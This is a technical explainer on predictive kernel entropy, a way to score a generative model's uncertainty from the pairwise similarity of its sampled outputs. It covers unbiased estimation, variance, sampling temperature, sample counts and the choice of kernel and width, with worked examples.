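# Predictive kernel entropy: measuring a generative model's uncertainty from the similarity of its sampled outputs

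## Background: why a generative model's uncertainty is hard to measure

Predictive kernel entropy measures how uncertain a generative model is about a particular input. Anyone who can run the model can compute it by drawing several outputs for the same input, measuring the similarity of each pair, and taking minus the average. The less alike the outputs are, the higher the value. Gruber and Buettner (2024) introduced the measure in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* and tested it on images, speech and text.

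A generative model is a machine-learning model that produces new data resembling its training data. For example, a large language model writes text in reply to a prompt, a diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step, and a text-to-speech model turns a written sentence into a waveform. Because chance plays a part in generation, these models can produce different outputs from the same input. For each input, the model defines a probability distribution P over possible outputs, and each output is one random draw from P.

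Nobody can write P down in full. A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different strings of ten tokens. But repeated sampling shows roughly how spread out P is. If a decent language model is asked "What is the capital of France?" twenty times, it will probably answer Paris every time, in a few different wordings. If the same model is asked repeatedly for the birth year of a minor medieval bishop, it may give several different years. A reader can see that the years conflict while the wordings of Paris all mean the same thing, even without knowing the correct answer to either question.

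### What an uncertainty score is for

A model's error is easy to measure when the right answer is known, but in ordinary use it isn't. Gruber and Buettner describe predictive uncertainty as an informal concept, implied to relate to the prediction error without requiring access to the true outcome. In practice, an uncertainty score should rank outputs by how likely they are to be wrong, so that a user can pick a threshold and treat everything above it as suspect. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes this use for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent outputs that are false or unsupported by the context. The user can then send a suspect answer to a person or run a further check.

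For this purpose, the order of the scores matters much more than their size, so it is not a problem that predictive kernel entropy ranges from −1 to 0 for many kernels. Kang and colleagues also distinguish scores for a question paired with a specific answer from scores for the question alone. Predictive kernel entropy is the second kind. It rates the uncertainty of the model's answers as a group and doesn't indicate which sampled answer is best.

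Even the leading models of late 2026 give many answers worth flagging. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a factual quiz, AA-Omniscience, and reports a guess rate: of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the share where it guessed instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the quiz with 6,000 questions across 42 topics, and argued that grading without a penalty for wrong answers gives models an incentive to attempt everything. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a guess rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

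These percentages are shares of only the questions that a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its wrong guesses make up a little under 5% of all questions. Still, a fluent wrong guess can look just like a correct answer, and an uncertainty score is one way to try to tell them apart.

### How to grade a score

Researchers test an uncertainty score by running the model on inputs with known answers and comparing the score with the model's error. The statistic they use depends on the kind of error. For images and speech, where the error is continuous, Gruber and Buettner use the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. For example, uncertainties of 1, 2 and 3 have a correlation of 1 with errors of 10, 20 and 30, −1 with errors of 30, 20 and 10, and 0.5 with errors of 10,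 30 and 20.

An answer to a quiz question is usually either right or wrong, and for that case Gruber and Buettner use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose four answers, listed from most to least uncertain, are wrong, right, wrong, right. They form four pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The first wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than both right ones, and the second has a higher score than only the last right one. Three of the four pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

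A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a random one has 0.5. If the AUROC is below 0.5, reversing the ranking would improve it. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a good value does not show where to set the threshold.

### Randomness in the task and gaps in knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons, which Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, illustrates with a die and the weather. Someone who knows that a die is fair still cannot predict the next roll. This uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from randomness or ambiguity in the task itself, and more data cannot remove it. A weather forecast is uncertain partly because the forecasting models are imperfect and some measurements are missing. This uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and better models or more data can reduce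 it.

Language generation involves both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kang and colleagues illustrate the first with a prompt that has several equally valid replies, and the second with a model trained mostly on English data that has to work in a language it has seen little of. Even a flawless model should give varied answers to "Name a fruit". The question about the bishop's birth year has one correct answer, so varied answers to it suggest a gap in the model's knowledge.

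Gaps in a model's knowledge matter most for detecting false statements, and Kang and colleagues link hallucination closely to epistemic uncertainty. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call answers that are both arbitrary and incorrect "confabulations". According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a model without the relevant knowledge may give incompatible answers to the same question in separate samples, which is why sampling is useful.

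Gruber interprets the kernel entropy of a single model as an estimate of *aleatoric* uncertainty, because it measures the randomness in the model's own predicted distribution, whatever its source. This interpretation is compatible, if a little awkward, with using kernel entropy to find gaps in knowledge. A language model that lacks a fact will often divide its probability among several candidates, so the gap shows up as randomness in the output. But a model may instead give the same wrong answer every time, which leaves no spread to measure.

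### Shannon entropy and what gets in its way

The standard measure of spread for a probability distribution is Shannon entropy,

−Σ p(y) log p(y),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes y. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it is largest when all outcomes are equally likely. For a classifier, which is a model that chooses from a fixed list of labels, the calculation is trivial, because the model returns a probability for every label on the list. Open-ended text has no such list. As Kang and colleagues point out, a language model produces a new distribution at every token and never a single distribution over whole answers.

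The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so one can estimate a language model's entropy by sampling texts and averaging their negative log-probabilities. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, warn that this average is hard to estimate well because improbable sentences, which have large negative log-probabilities, dominate it. Even a perfect estimate would count different wordings of the same meaning as uncertainty.

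Shannon entropy over strings does not distinguish a choice between two phrasings from a choice between two cities, as an example from Kuhn and colleagues shows. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The Shannon entropy is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" at the same probability, the entropy is still 0.94, although the model now puts 90% of its probability on the correct city. Semantic entropy, a rival score, adds up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning before taking the entropy, which gives 0.33 in the second case.

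Length also distorts the number. If every token in a text has probability 0.9, a text of five tokens has probability 0.59 and a text of fifty tokens has probability 0.005. The negative log probability is 0.53 for the short text and 5.3 for the long one, although the model's confidence in each token is the same. The obvious fix is to divide by the number of tokens. Kuhn and colleagues interpret this as assuming that expected uncertainty does not depend on length, which is roughly true in some settings and doubtful in others. In TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, reference answers are typically short, so a long reply may well be less certain.

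All of this assumes that the probabilities are available. Gruber and Buettner observed in 2024 that closed-source language models, which outsiders can use but not inspect, often do not provide them. Diffusion models learn the distribution of their training images, but often in a form that only lets the user generate samples, so the user has no probabilities to put into the formula.

### Similarity in place of probability

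Any generative model can produce samples, and a kernel makes it possible to measure uncertainty from samples alone. A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two objects are. A common choice for vectors is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), where ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between x and y, and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With γ = 1, identical points have similarity 1, points one unit apart have similarity 0.37, and points two units apart have similarity 0.02.

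A similarity function k is a kernel only if it is symmetric and *positive semi-definite*. This means that each object corresponds to a vector in some space, possibly one with infinitely many dimensions, and k(x, y) is the inner product of the vectors for x and y. Some similarity ratings can't come from a kernel. For example, suppose someone rates three texts, giving similarity 1 to A and B, 1 to B and C, 0 to A and C, and 1 to each text with itself. Each text's vector would have length 1, and two vectors of length 1 have an inner product of 1 only if they are equal. A and B would therefore have the same vector, as would B and C. But then A and C would also have the same vector, and their similarity would have to be 1, not 0.

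The distance between raw strings of letters is a poor measure of how similar their content is. For example, "It's Rome" looks more like "It's Paris" than "The capital of France is Paris" does. An embedding map addresses this problem. It is a pretrained model that turns outputs into vectors, with similar content mapped to nearby vectors. A good one places the two sentences about Paris close together and the one about Rome further away. The kernel then compares the vectors.

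Predictive kernel entropy measures a model's uncertainty by sampling several outputs for the same input and comparing how similar they are. The crudest kernel assigns similarity 1 to answers that mean the same and 0 to answers that don't. If the model answers Paris, Rome and London with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, two independent samples agree with probability 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of Rome, they agree with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. With this kernel, the entropy is the negative of the probability of agreement, so higher values mean less certainty. It is −0.42 in the first case and −0.82 in the second. The second value is lower, as it should be, because 90% of the answers mean Paris. In practice, the negative of the average similarity between pairs in a handful of samples estimates the kernel entropy without requiring the probabilities.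 An RBF kernel on embeddings also gives answers that are close but not identical a similarity between 0 and 1.

Gruber and Buettner posted their preprint in October 2023 and published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna in 2024. They objected that researchers had been solving the problem separately for each medium, so that a method for question answering could not be used for images. Kernel entropy is older than their work. They follow a 2007 paper by Dawid in using the term, and Gruber traces the first score of this family to Eaton in 1981. Gruber and Buettner added a theory that splits a generative model's error into parts and includes kernel entropy, and they ran experiments in three media. Gruber later fitted the result into a broader account of uncertainty in a doctoral thesis at Goethe University Frankfurt, defended on 17 July 2025.

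## Computing the score from a handful of samples

The kernel entropy of a distribution P is minus the expected similarity of two draws from it:

H(P) = −E[k(X, X′)],

where X and X′ are independent draws from P. If P is a model's output distribution for one input, H(P) is the predictive kernel entropy for that input. Like a mean or a variance, it is a fixed property of P, and samples can only estimate it.

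The definition also has a geometric meaning, because a kernel value is an inner product of two vectors. Since the two draws are independent, the expected inner product of their vectors equals the inner product of the average vector with itself. Kernel entropy is therefore minus the squared length of the average vector, so it is never above 0. Suppose every output has a vector of length 1, as it does with the RBF kernel. If all the vectors point the same way, their average also has length 1 and the entropy is −1. If they point in many different directions, their average is short and the entropy is close to 0. For these unit vectors, H(P) + 1 is the variance around their average.

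### Exact matches and older measures of diversity

With an exact-match kernel, like the one in the Paris example, kernel entropy is minus the probability that two draws agree. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals

H(P) = −Σ pᵢ².

In *Measurement of Diversity*, Simpson (1949) proposed this sum of squares as a measure of how concentrated a population is, and interpreted it as the probability that two individuals, chosen independently at random, belong to the same group. With Z groups, the sum ranges from 1/Z, when all the groups are the same size, to 1, when one group contains everybody. Any kernel with values between 0 and 1 gives an entropy between −1 and 0, but the exact-match entropy can't exceed −1/Z. A yes-or-no question therefore has a maximum entropy of −0.5, while an open question with a hundred equally likely answers has an entropy of −0.01, so one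 threshold is unlikely to suit both kinds of question.

Ecologists usually report the Gini-Simpson index, 1 − Σ pᵢ², which is the probability that two random individuals belong to different groups. It equals H(P) + 1. Rao (1980), in *Diversity and Dissimilarity Coefficients*, credits the index to Gini in 1912 and to Simpson, and generalises it. Rao starts from any non-negative, symmetric measure of the difference between two individuals, and defines diversity as the average difference between two random ones. For example, if the difference is the squared distance between two vectors of measurements, the diversity is twice the total variance. The general measure is now called Rao's quadratic entropy. If difference is 1 minus similarity, the quadratic entropy is 1 minus the expected similarity of two draws, as an example in Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) shows. This is again H(P)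 + 1, for any kernel with values up to 1.

Rao also considered starting from the average similarity S of two draws, and suggested either 1 − S or −log S as the diversity. The logarithm leads to a different family of measures. In 1961, Rényi, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, defined the entropy of order α as

Hα(P) = (1/(1 − α)) log₂ Σ pᵢ^α

for positive α other than 1. As α approaches 1, this becomes Shannon entropy. At α = 2 it is −log₂ Σ pᵢ², which is minus the logarithm of the probability that two draws match. This order-2 quantity also has the name collision entropy, and nLab's *Rényi entropy* notes that it is never larger than Shannon entropy. The earlier example of Paris, Rome and London has a collision entropy of 0.87 in natural logarithms, against a Shannon entropy of 0.94. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, −Σ pᵢ² and −log Σ pᵢ² always put distributions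 in the same order. The names are less tidy than the mathematics: *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) warns that some writers use "quadratic entropy" for Rényi's order-2 measure as well as for Rao's.

Squaring the probabilities gives rare answers very little weight. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer with probability 0.9. If a single alternative has the remaining 0.1, the exact-match kernel entropy is −0.82 and the Shannon entropy is 0.33. If a hundred alternatives share the 0.1 equally, the kernel entropy rises only to −0.81, while the Shannon entropy rises to 0.79. This probably matters little for finding errors, since the chance that the model departs from its main answer matters more than how many alternatives there are. It also makes kernel entropy easier to estimate, because ten samples can't reveal a hundred rare alternatives.

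### From samples to a score

Gruber and Buettner set out the calculation as a short algorithm.

1. Sample n outputs, a₁ to aₙ, from the model for the same input. At least two are necessary.
2. If there is an embedding map, replace each output with its vector.
3. Evaluate the kernel for every pair of samples, leaving out the pairs that match a sample with itself.
4. Average these values and change the sign.

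As a formula, the estimate is

Ĥ = −(1/(n(n − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ k(aᵢ, aⱼ).

The double sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. A kernel is symmetric, so a program can evaluate each pair once and average the n(n − 1)/2 values.

Suppose five samples give the answers A, A, A, B and C. With the exact-match kernel, the similarities are as follows, with a dash for each self-pair.

| | A | A | A | B | C |
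|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Six of the 20 entries are 1, so the average is 0.30 and the score is −0.30. If the five self-pairs were included, 11 of 25 entries would be 1 and the score would be −0.44. With exact matches, the average can be computed without the table from Simpson's formula, Σ c(c − 1)/(n(n − 1)), where c is the number of times each answer occurs. The counts are 3, 1 and 1, which gives 6/20 again. A kernel that gave A and B a similarity of 0.5 would lower the score to −0.45.

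The repeated answers have to stay in the sample because the three A's are the only sign that the model has a preference. If a program removes duplicates before the calculation, it keeps only A, B and C, which never match, and the score is 0.

Some kernels take negative values. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embedding vectors, runs from −1 to 1. The true kernel entropy still can't be above 0, but an estimate can. For example, three vectors spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine similarity of −0.5 in every pair, so the score is +0.5. The similarities over all n² pairs, including self-pairs, add up to the squared length of the sum of the normalized vectors, which is at least 0. The self-pairs contribute n, so the others add up to at least −n, and the score is at most 1/(n − 1), or 0.11 for ten outputs. A correct implementation can therefore return a slightly positive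 score, and there is no reason to cut it off at 0.

### Leaving out the self-pairs

Leaving out the self-pairs makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that the average score over many fresh sets of samples would approach H(P). When i and j are different, aᵢ and aⱼ are independent draws from P, so the expected value of k(aᵢ, aⱼ) is −H(P) by definition. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when the terms depend on one another, as these do whenever two pairs share an output. The average over pairs therefore has expected value −H(P), and changing the sign gives H(P). Simpson called the exact-match version of this "almost obvious", since the estimate is the proportion of pairs in the sample that match.

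An output is not independent of itself, so the proof fails for self-pairs. If k(x, x) = 1, each self-pair contributes a 1 whatever the distribution looks like. Averaging over all n² pairs gives

Ĥself = −1/n + (1 − 1/n) Ĥ.

In the example, Ĥself is −0.20 − 0.8 × 0.30 = −0.44, as before. On average, Ĥself is too low by (1 + H(P))/n, which makes the model look more certain than it is. The error is greatest for the most uncertain models. With five samples, Ĥself gives −0.20 for a model that never repeats itself, although its true entropy is about 0. A model that always gives the same answer scores −1 under either formula.

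If n is the same for every input, Ĥself is the same increasing linear function of Ĥ for all of them, so this bias doesn't change the ranking, the AUROC, or the Pearson correlation with the error. It does change thresholds. At n = 5, a threshold of −0.35 for the version without self-pairs corresponds to −0.48 for the version with them, so anyone who copies a threshold from one program to another needs to know which version each uses.

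Including self-pairs can rank questions wrongly if n varies. Suppose one question has five sampled answers, all different, and another has twenty, of which 10% of the pairs match. The unbiased scores are 0 and −0.10, so the first question is more uncertain. With self-pairs, the scores are −0.20 and −0.145, and the order reverses. The order can also change at fixed n if k(x, x) is not constant. For example, if k is a plain inner product of embeddings with different lengths, the self-pairs add a term that depends on those lengths and is unrelated to how well the outputs agree.

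Shannon entropy has no equally simple correction. Consider a model that gives two answers with probability 0.5 each, and take two samples. Half the time the samples match, and their observed proportions give a Shannon entropy of 0. When they differ, the estimate is 0.69, which is the true value. The average estimate is therefore 0.35, half the true value. The kernel scores in the same two cases are −1 and 0, which average to the correct value of −0.5.

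The general reason is that the expected value of anything calculated from n samples is a polynomial in the probabilities, of degree at most n. The sum of squares is a polynomial of degree 2, so two samples are enough for an unbiased estimate. Shannon entropy contains logarithms, so it is not a polynomial. Lande (1996), in *Statistics and partitioning of species diversity, and similarity among multiple communities*, noted that of the three most common measures of species diversity (the number of species, Shannon's measure and Simpson's), only Simpson's has an unbiased estimator. The bias of the other two depends on unknown features of the population, so we can't simply subtract it. Rényi's order-2 entropy has no unbiased estimator either. Taking the logarithm of an unbiased estimate of the sum of squares introduces bias, and if no two sampled answers match, that estimate is 0 and its logarithm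 is undefined.

The problem affects semantic entropy, a Shannon entropy over meanings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared count-based estimates from 5 to 100 answers with a reference value calculated from the model's own probabilities, and found that the estimates were typically too low at practical sample sizes. *SENECA* (2026) proposes a correction meant to account for answers that have not yet appeared, and reports better accuracy than existing estimators with small samples in simulations on 72 distributions. Kernel entropy doesn't need such a correction, but it may not have a higher AUROC as a result, because AUROC depends only on how the questions are ranked, and a bias that is similar across questions changes the ranking little.

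### How noisy ten samples are

An unbiased estimate can still be far off on any single occasion. Gruber and Buettner quote a standard formula for the variance of an average over pairs, which for kernel entropy reads

Var(Ĥ) = (2/(n(n − 1))) ζ₂ + (4(n − 2)/(n(n − 1))) ζ₁.

The first quantity, ζ₂, is the variance of the kernel value for a single random pair of outputs. The second, ζ₁, is the variance, over outputs x from the model, of the expected similarity between x and a fresh draw. This expected similarity is high for common answers and low for odd ones, so ζ₁ measures how much the outputs vary in how typical they are.

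If the kernel counts only exact matches, a pair of samples matches with probability Σ pᵢ², so ζ₂ = Σ pᵢ² (1 − Σ pᵢ²). A fresh draw matches answer i with probability pᵢ, so ζ₁ = Σ pᵢ³ − (Σ pᵢ²)². Substituting these gives exactly the variance that Simpson published in 1949.

With ten samples, the score is noisier for a model that divides its probability 90/10 between two answers than for one that divides it 50/50. For the 50/50 model, ζ₂ is 0.25 and ζ₁ is 0, because both answers are equally typical. The variance is 0.25 × 2/90 = 0.0056, so the standard deviation is 0.075. For the 90/10 model, ζ₂ is 0.148 and ζ₁ is 0.058. The variance is 0.0033 + 0.0205 = 0.024, so the standard deviation is 0.15. The more confident model has the noisier score because its score depends on how many times the rare answer turns up. The true value is −0.82, but with probability 0.35 the rare answer doesn't appear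 at all and the score is −1, and with probability 0.39 it appears once and the score is −0.80.

The formula also shows how quickly the noise falls with more samples.

| Samples | Standard deviation, 50/50 | Standard deviation, 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.036 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

The 90/10 column shows the usual pattern. When ζ₁ is above 0 and n is large, the standard deviation is about 2√(ζ₁/n), so halving it takes four times as many samples. The standard deviation falls faster in the 50/50 column because ζ₁ is 0 there. For any kernel with values between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most 1/√(2n), or about 0.22 for ten samples.

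These errors are large on a scale from −1 to 0, so a score of −0.80 from ten answers is a rough estimate. Ranking requires less precision. With ten samples from each model, the 50/50 model gets the higher uncertainty score 94% of the time, the scores tie 4% of the time, and the order is wrong 2% of the time. With five samples from each, these figures are 76%, 19% and 5%. Pairs of questions with closer true entropies are harder to rank, and a real collection of questions contains many of them.

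### Independent draws

This calculation assumes that the outputs are independent draws from the same distribution. Gruber and Buettner list this assumption as a limitation but say it usually holds for samples from an individual model. Separate requests with the same prompt and settings satisfy it, as long as none carries over information from the others.

Some shortcuts do not produce independent samples from the model. If a user asks a language model for ten answers in a single reply, each answer depends on the ones before it, and the model may avoid repeating itself. Beam search, a method that looks for the most probable texts, returns a list of distinct candidates, so their spread is little guide to how often the model would give each one. A server that stores replies and sends the same one again makes the model seem more certain than it is.

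A subtler mistake is to choose when to stop sampling based on the answers. Suppose a program takes two samples and stops if they match, but otherwise takes a third. For a 50/50 model, the first two match half the time, giving a score of −1. In the other half, the third sample matches one of the first two, so one pair in three matches and the score is −0.33. The average is −0.67, although the true entropy is −0.5. Simpson showed that varying the sample size causes no bias if every sample has at least two members and its size does not depend on which groups they belong to. A program can therefore take fewer samples when the server is busy, but stopping early because the answers agree needs a different analysis.

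### Sampling temperature

The distribution P depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. For language models, the most important setting is the temperature, T. Sampling at temperature T is equivalent to raising the model's probability for each possible next token to the power 1/T, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens more strongly, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even.

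Suppose Paris, Rome and London are single tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. At temperature T = 0.5 these become 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, and the exact-match entropy falls from −0.42 to −0.50. At T = 2 they become 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19, and the entropy rises to −0.36. The entropy changes even though the model is the same, so scores are comparable only if the temperature was the same.

Sampling at a low temperature can hide a model's uncertainty. At T = 1, a model that is split 90/10 between two answers gives the same answer ten times in a row with probability 0.35. At T = 0.5, the split becomes roughly 99/1 and that probability rises to 0.88, so the score is usually −1, the same as for a model with no uncertainty. A high temperature can make a model look uncertain even on easy questions, because unlikely tokens start to appear in its answers.

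Gruber and Buettner sampled their text answers at T = 0.5, following Kuhn and colleagues, and did not report a comparison with other temperatures. The available comparisons use semantic entropy and related scores, which rely on the same kind of samples, so they are only indirect evidence about kernel entropy. In most of them, a higher temperature worked better. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) tested models on writing correct calls to software tools. Relative to T = 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced the average AUROC of a version of semantic entropy by up to 0.09. Raising it to 1.5 added up to 0.04, but raising it further undid the gain. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026), which asked models questions about pictures, got its best results at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.

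In a comparison in *Inv-Entropy* (2025), the AUROC of semantic entropy rose steadily with temperature, from 0.55 at T = 0.3 to 0.70 at T = 1 and 0.77 at T = 1.4. The AUROC of LUQ, another sampling-based score, fluctuated, with values of 0.57, 0.74, 0.65 and 0.77 at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7, 1 and 1.4. Each figure has a margin of about 0.05, so some of that fluctuation may be chance. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that raising the temperature did not consistently improve AUROC. Higher temperatures generally produced more varied answers, but some of the added variety was unrelated to hallucination, and the best temperature depended on the dataset.

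T = 1 looks like a sensible starting temperature for the samples used to compute the score, and 0.5 looks low. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) finds that most of the scores it compares do best near T = 1, and points out that the displayed answer can use a different temperature. A program can generate a cautious answer to display at a low temperature, then take ten more samples at T = 1 to measure the uncertainty.

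### How many outputs to sample

The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of outputs. Ten outputs make 45 pairs, twenty make 190 and a hundred make 4,950. In practice, this rarely limits n. A language model with 13 billion parameters needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or roughly 26 billion, to produce one token. Comparing two embeddings of 384 numbers, the size Gruber and Buettner used in their main text experiments, takes about a thousand operations, so all 45 comparisons for ten outputs take about 50,000. For a related estimator, Gruber and Buettner mention versions that reduce computation by not comparing every pair, but advise against them because they are less accurate and generating the samples takes far more computation than comparing them.

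Comparing the answers takes much more compute if each comparison needs its own run of a neural network. Some scores judge similarity with a cross-encoder, a model that reads two texts together, so ten answers require at least 45 runs. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) avoids this in a related score by embedding all the answers in one batch and calculating the similarities from the distances between the vectors. Predictive kernel entropy with an embedding map can also embed the answers in one batch. With cosine similarity, a program doesn't need to compare pairs. It scales each of the n vectors to length 1, adds them up, takes the squared length of the sum, subtracts n for the self-pairs and divides by n(n − 1). The score is the negative of the result.

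Adding another sample therefore takes extra compute mainly to generate it. Gruber and Buettner generated 20 answers per question for CoQA, a dataset of questions asked in conversations about a text, and 10 for TriviaQA. When they tested OPT-13B, an open language model with 13 billion parameters, on CoQA, the AUROC of kernel entropy kept rising as they generated more answers per question. They expected more samples to improve their main results too.

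Results for other scores suggest that the gains from extra samples become small fairly soon. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, most of the improvement came between 5 samples and about 15 to 20, with little after that. In the function-calling tests, going from 10 samples to 30 added 0.01 to 0.03 to the average AUROC, and 40 were no better than 30. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that AUROC stayed largely stable from 5 answers to 25 for a Llama model on Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions. Calibration (how well a stated confidence matches the actual frequency of correct answers) did improve, but that gain began to level off beyond roughly 10 answers.

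A curve that keeps rising and one that flattens out do not necessarily conflict. More samples make the estimate less noisy, and the first few additions help most. In the 90/10 example, going from 5 samples to 10 lowers the standard deviation by about 0.07, while going from 20 to 40 lowers it by only about 0.03. Even the exact entropy would not separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so AUROC levels off below 1. How soon it levels off depends on the model, the questions and the kernel. The flat result from 5 answers onwards is harder to reconcile with the OPT-13B test, but the two come from different models, datasets and sets of scores.

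Ten to twenty samples seem reasonable for a question-answering system, though getting a precise value for a single question, rather than ranking many, requires more. Sometimes even ten samples are not worth the extra computation. In the function-calling tests, adjusting the temperature or the number of samples let the version of semantic entropy tested there match a score based on the probability of a single output, or beat it by at most 0.02, and only on tasks where a suitable tool was available. The single-output score takes less computation but requires access to the model's probabilities.

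## Choosing the embedding and the kernel

The embedding and the kernel determine which differences between outputs count as uncertainty. Outputs with distant vectors raise the score even if they mean the same thing, while differences that don't change the vector add nothing, however obvious they are to a reader. The right choice depends on the task. In a history quiz, 1431 and 1432 are different answers, at least one of which is wrong, whereas 67 million and 68 million are practically the same estimate of a country's population.

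### Four common kernels

Gruber and Buettner used four kernels that compare vectors. The last column of the table gives the similarity of the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with γ = 1 and c = 2.

| Kernel | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RBF | exp(−γ‖x − y‖²) | 0.45 |
| Laplacian | exp(−γ‖x − y‖₁) | 0.30 |
| Polynomial | ((⟨x, y⟩ + 1)/c)³ | 0.51 |
| Cosine | ⟨x, y⟩/(‖x‖ ‖y‖) | 0.60 |

Here ⟨x, y⟩ is the inner product, ‖x − y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, and c is a scaling constant.

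For vectors of length 1, the RBF, polynomial and cosine kernels rank pairs by similarity in the same order. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y) to write the RBF kernel as exp(−2γ(1 − cos(x, y))). The polynomial kernel becomes ((cos(x, y) + 1)/c)³, and both increase with the cosine.

The Laplacian kernel can give a different result, because it also depends on how a difference is spread over the coordinates. If two vectors with 384 coordinates are a Euclidean distance of 1 apart, the sum of their absolute differences is 1 when they differ in a single coordinate and 19.6 when the difference is spread evenly. With γ = 1, the similarity is 0.37 in the first case and about three in a billion in the second.

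### The width of the kernel

A large γ makes the RBF kernel narrow, so only very close vectors have a noticeable similarity. Some papers give a width σ instead, where γ = 1/(2σ²).

Suppose a model gives several answers to each of three questions, and the answers' embeddings have length 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every pair of answers has a cosine similarity of 0.95 for the first question, 0.85 for the second, and 0.50 for the third. The kernel entropies are then as follows.

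| γ | Cosine 0.95 | Cosine 0.85 | Cosine 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.999 | −0.997 | −0.990 |
| 1 | −0.905 | −0.741 | −0.368 |
| 10 | −0.368 | −0.050 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With γ = 0.01, all three scores are within 0.01 of −1. With γ = 100, all are 0 to three decimal places. Both extremes give the questions nearly identical scores, but a kernel that is too wide is less harmful than one that is too narrow. When γ is very small, the similarity is nearly 1 − γ‖x − y‖², so the score is almost a rescaled version of the cosine score. This preserves the ranking and therefore the AUROC. When γ is very large, a rewording counts as a completely different answer, and the score depends almost entirely on how many answers are near-duplicates.

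A narrow kernel can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a model answers one question with two conflicting statements equally often, each always worded the same way, and the two statements have a cosine similarity of 0.5. It answers another question with a single claim in many different wordings, any two of which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. With the cosine kernel, the predictive kernel entropy is −0.75 for the conflicting answers and −0.80 for the reworded ones, which correctly ranks the conflicting answers as more uncertain. With an RBF kernel with γ = 10, the values are −0.50 and −0.02, so the reworded answers rank as more uncertain.

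A narrow kernel sometimes works best. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, which feeds RBF similarities into a different final formula, tried seven widths from σ = 0.1 to 0.7, or γ from 50 down to about 1. The narrowest had the highest average AUROC for all six language models, and the widest scored 0.02 to 0.07 lower. The best width may be narrower still, since the paper tested none below 0.1. The paper also chose the width using the same results it reports, so the gain is probably a little smaller on new data.

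Other papers use very different values of γ. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) fixes γ at 1 for every dataset and notes that earlier experiments on AmbigInst, a synthetic collection of ambiguous instructions, used γ = 100.

A γ that works well for one embedding map may work poorly for another. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared embedding similarities with human ratings from 0 to 1. For sentence pairs that people rated between 0 and 0.2, most embedding models gave cosine similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, but models from the E5 family gave 0.6 to 1. With γ = 1, the lower ends of these ranges, 0.2 and 0.6, become RBF similarities of 0.20 and 0.45. The same γ therefore gives unrelated answers higher RBF similarities with E5 than with most other models.

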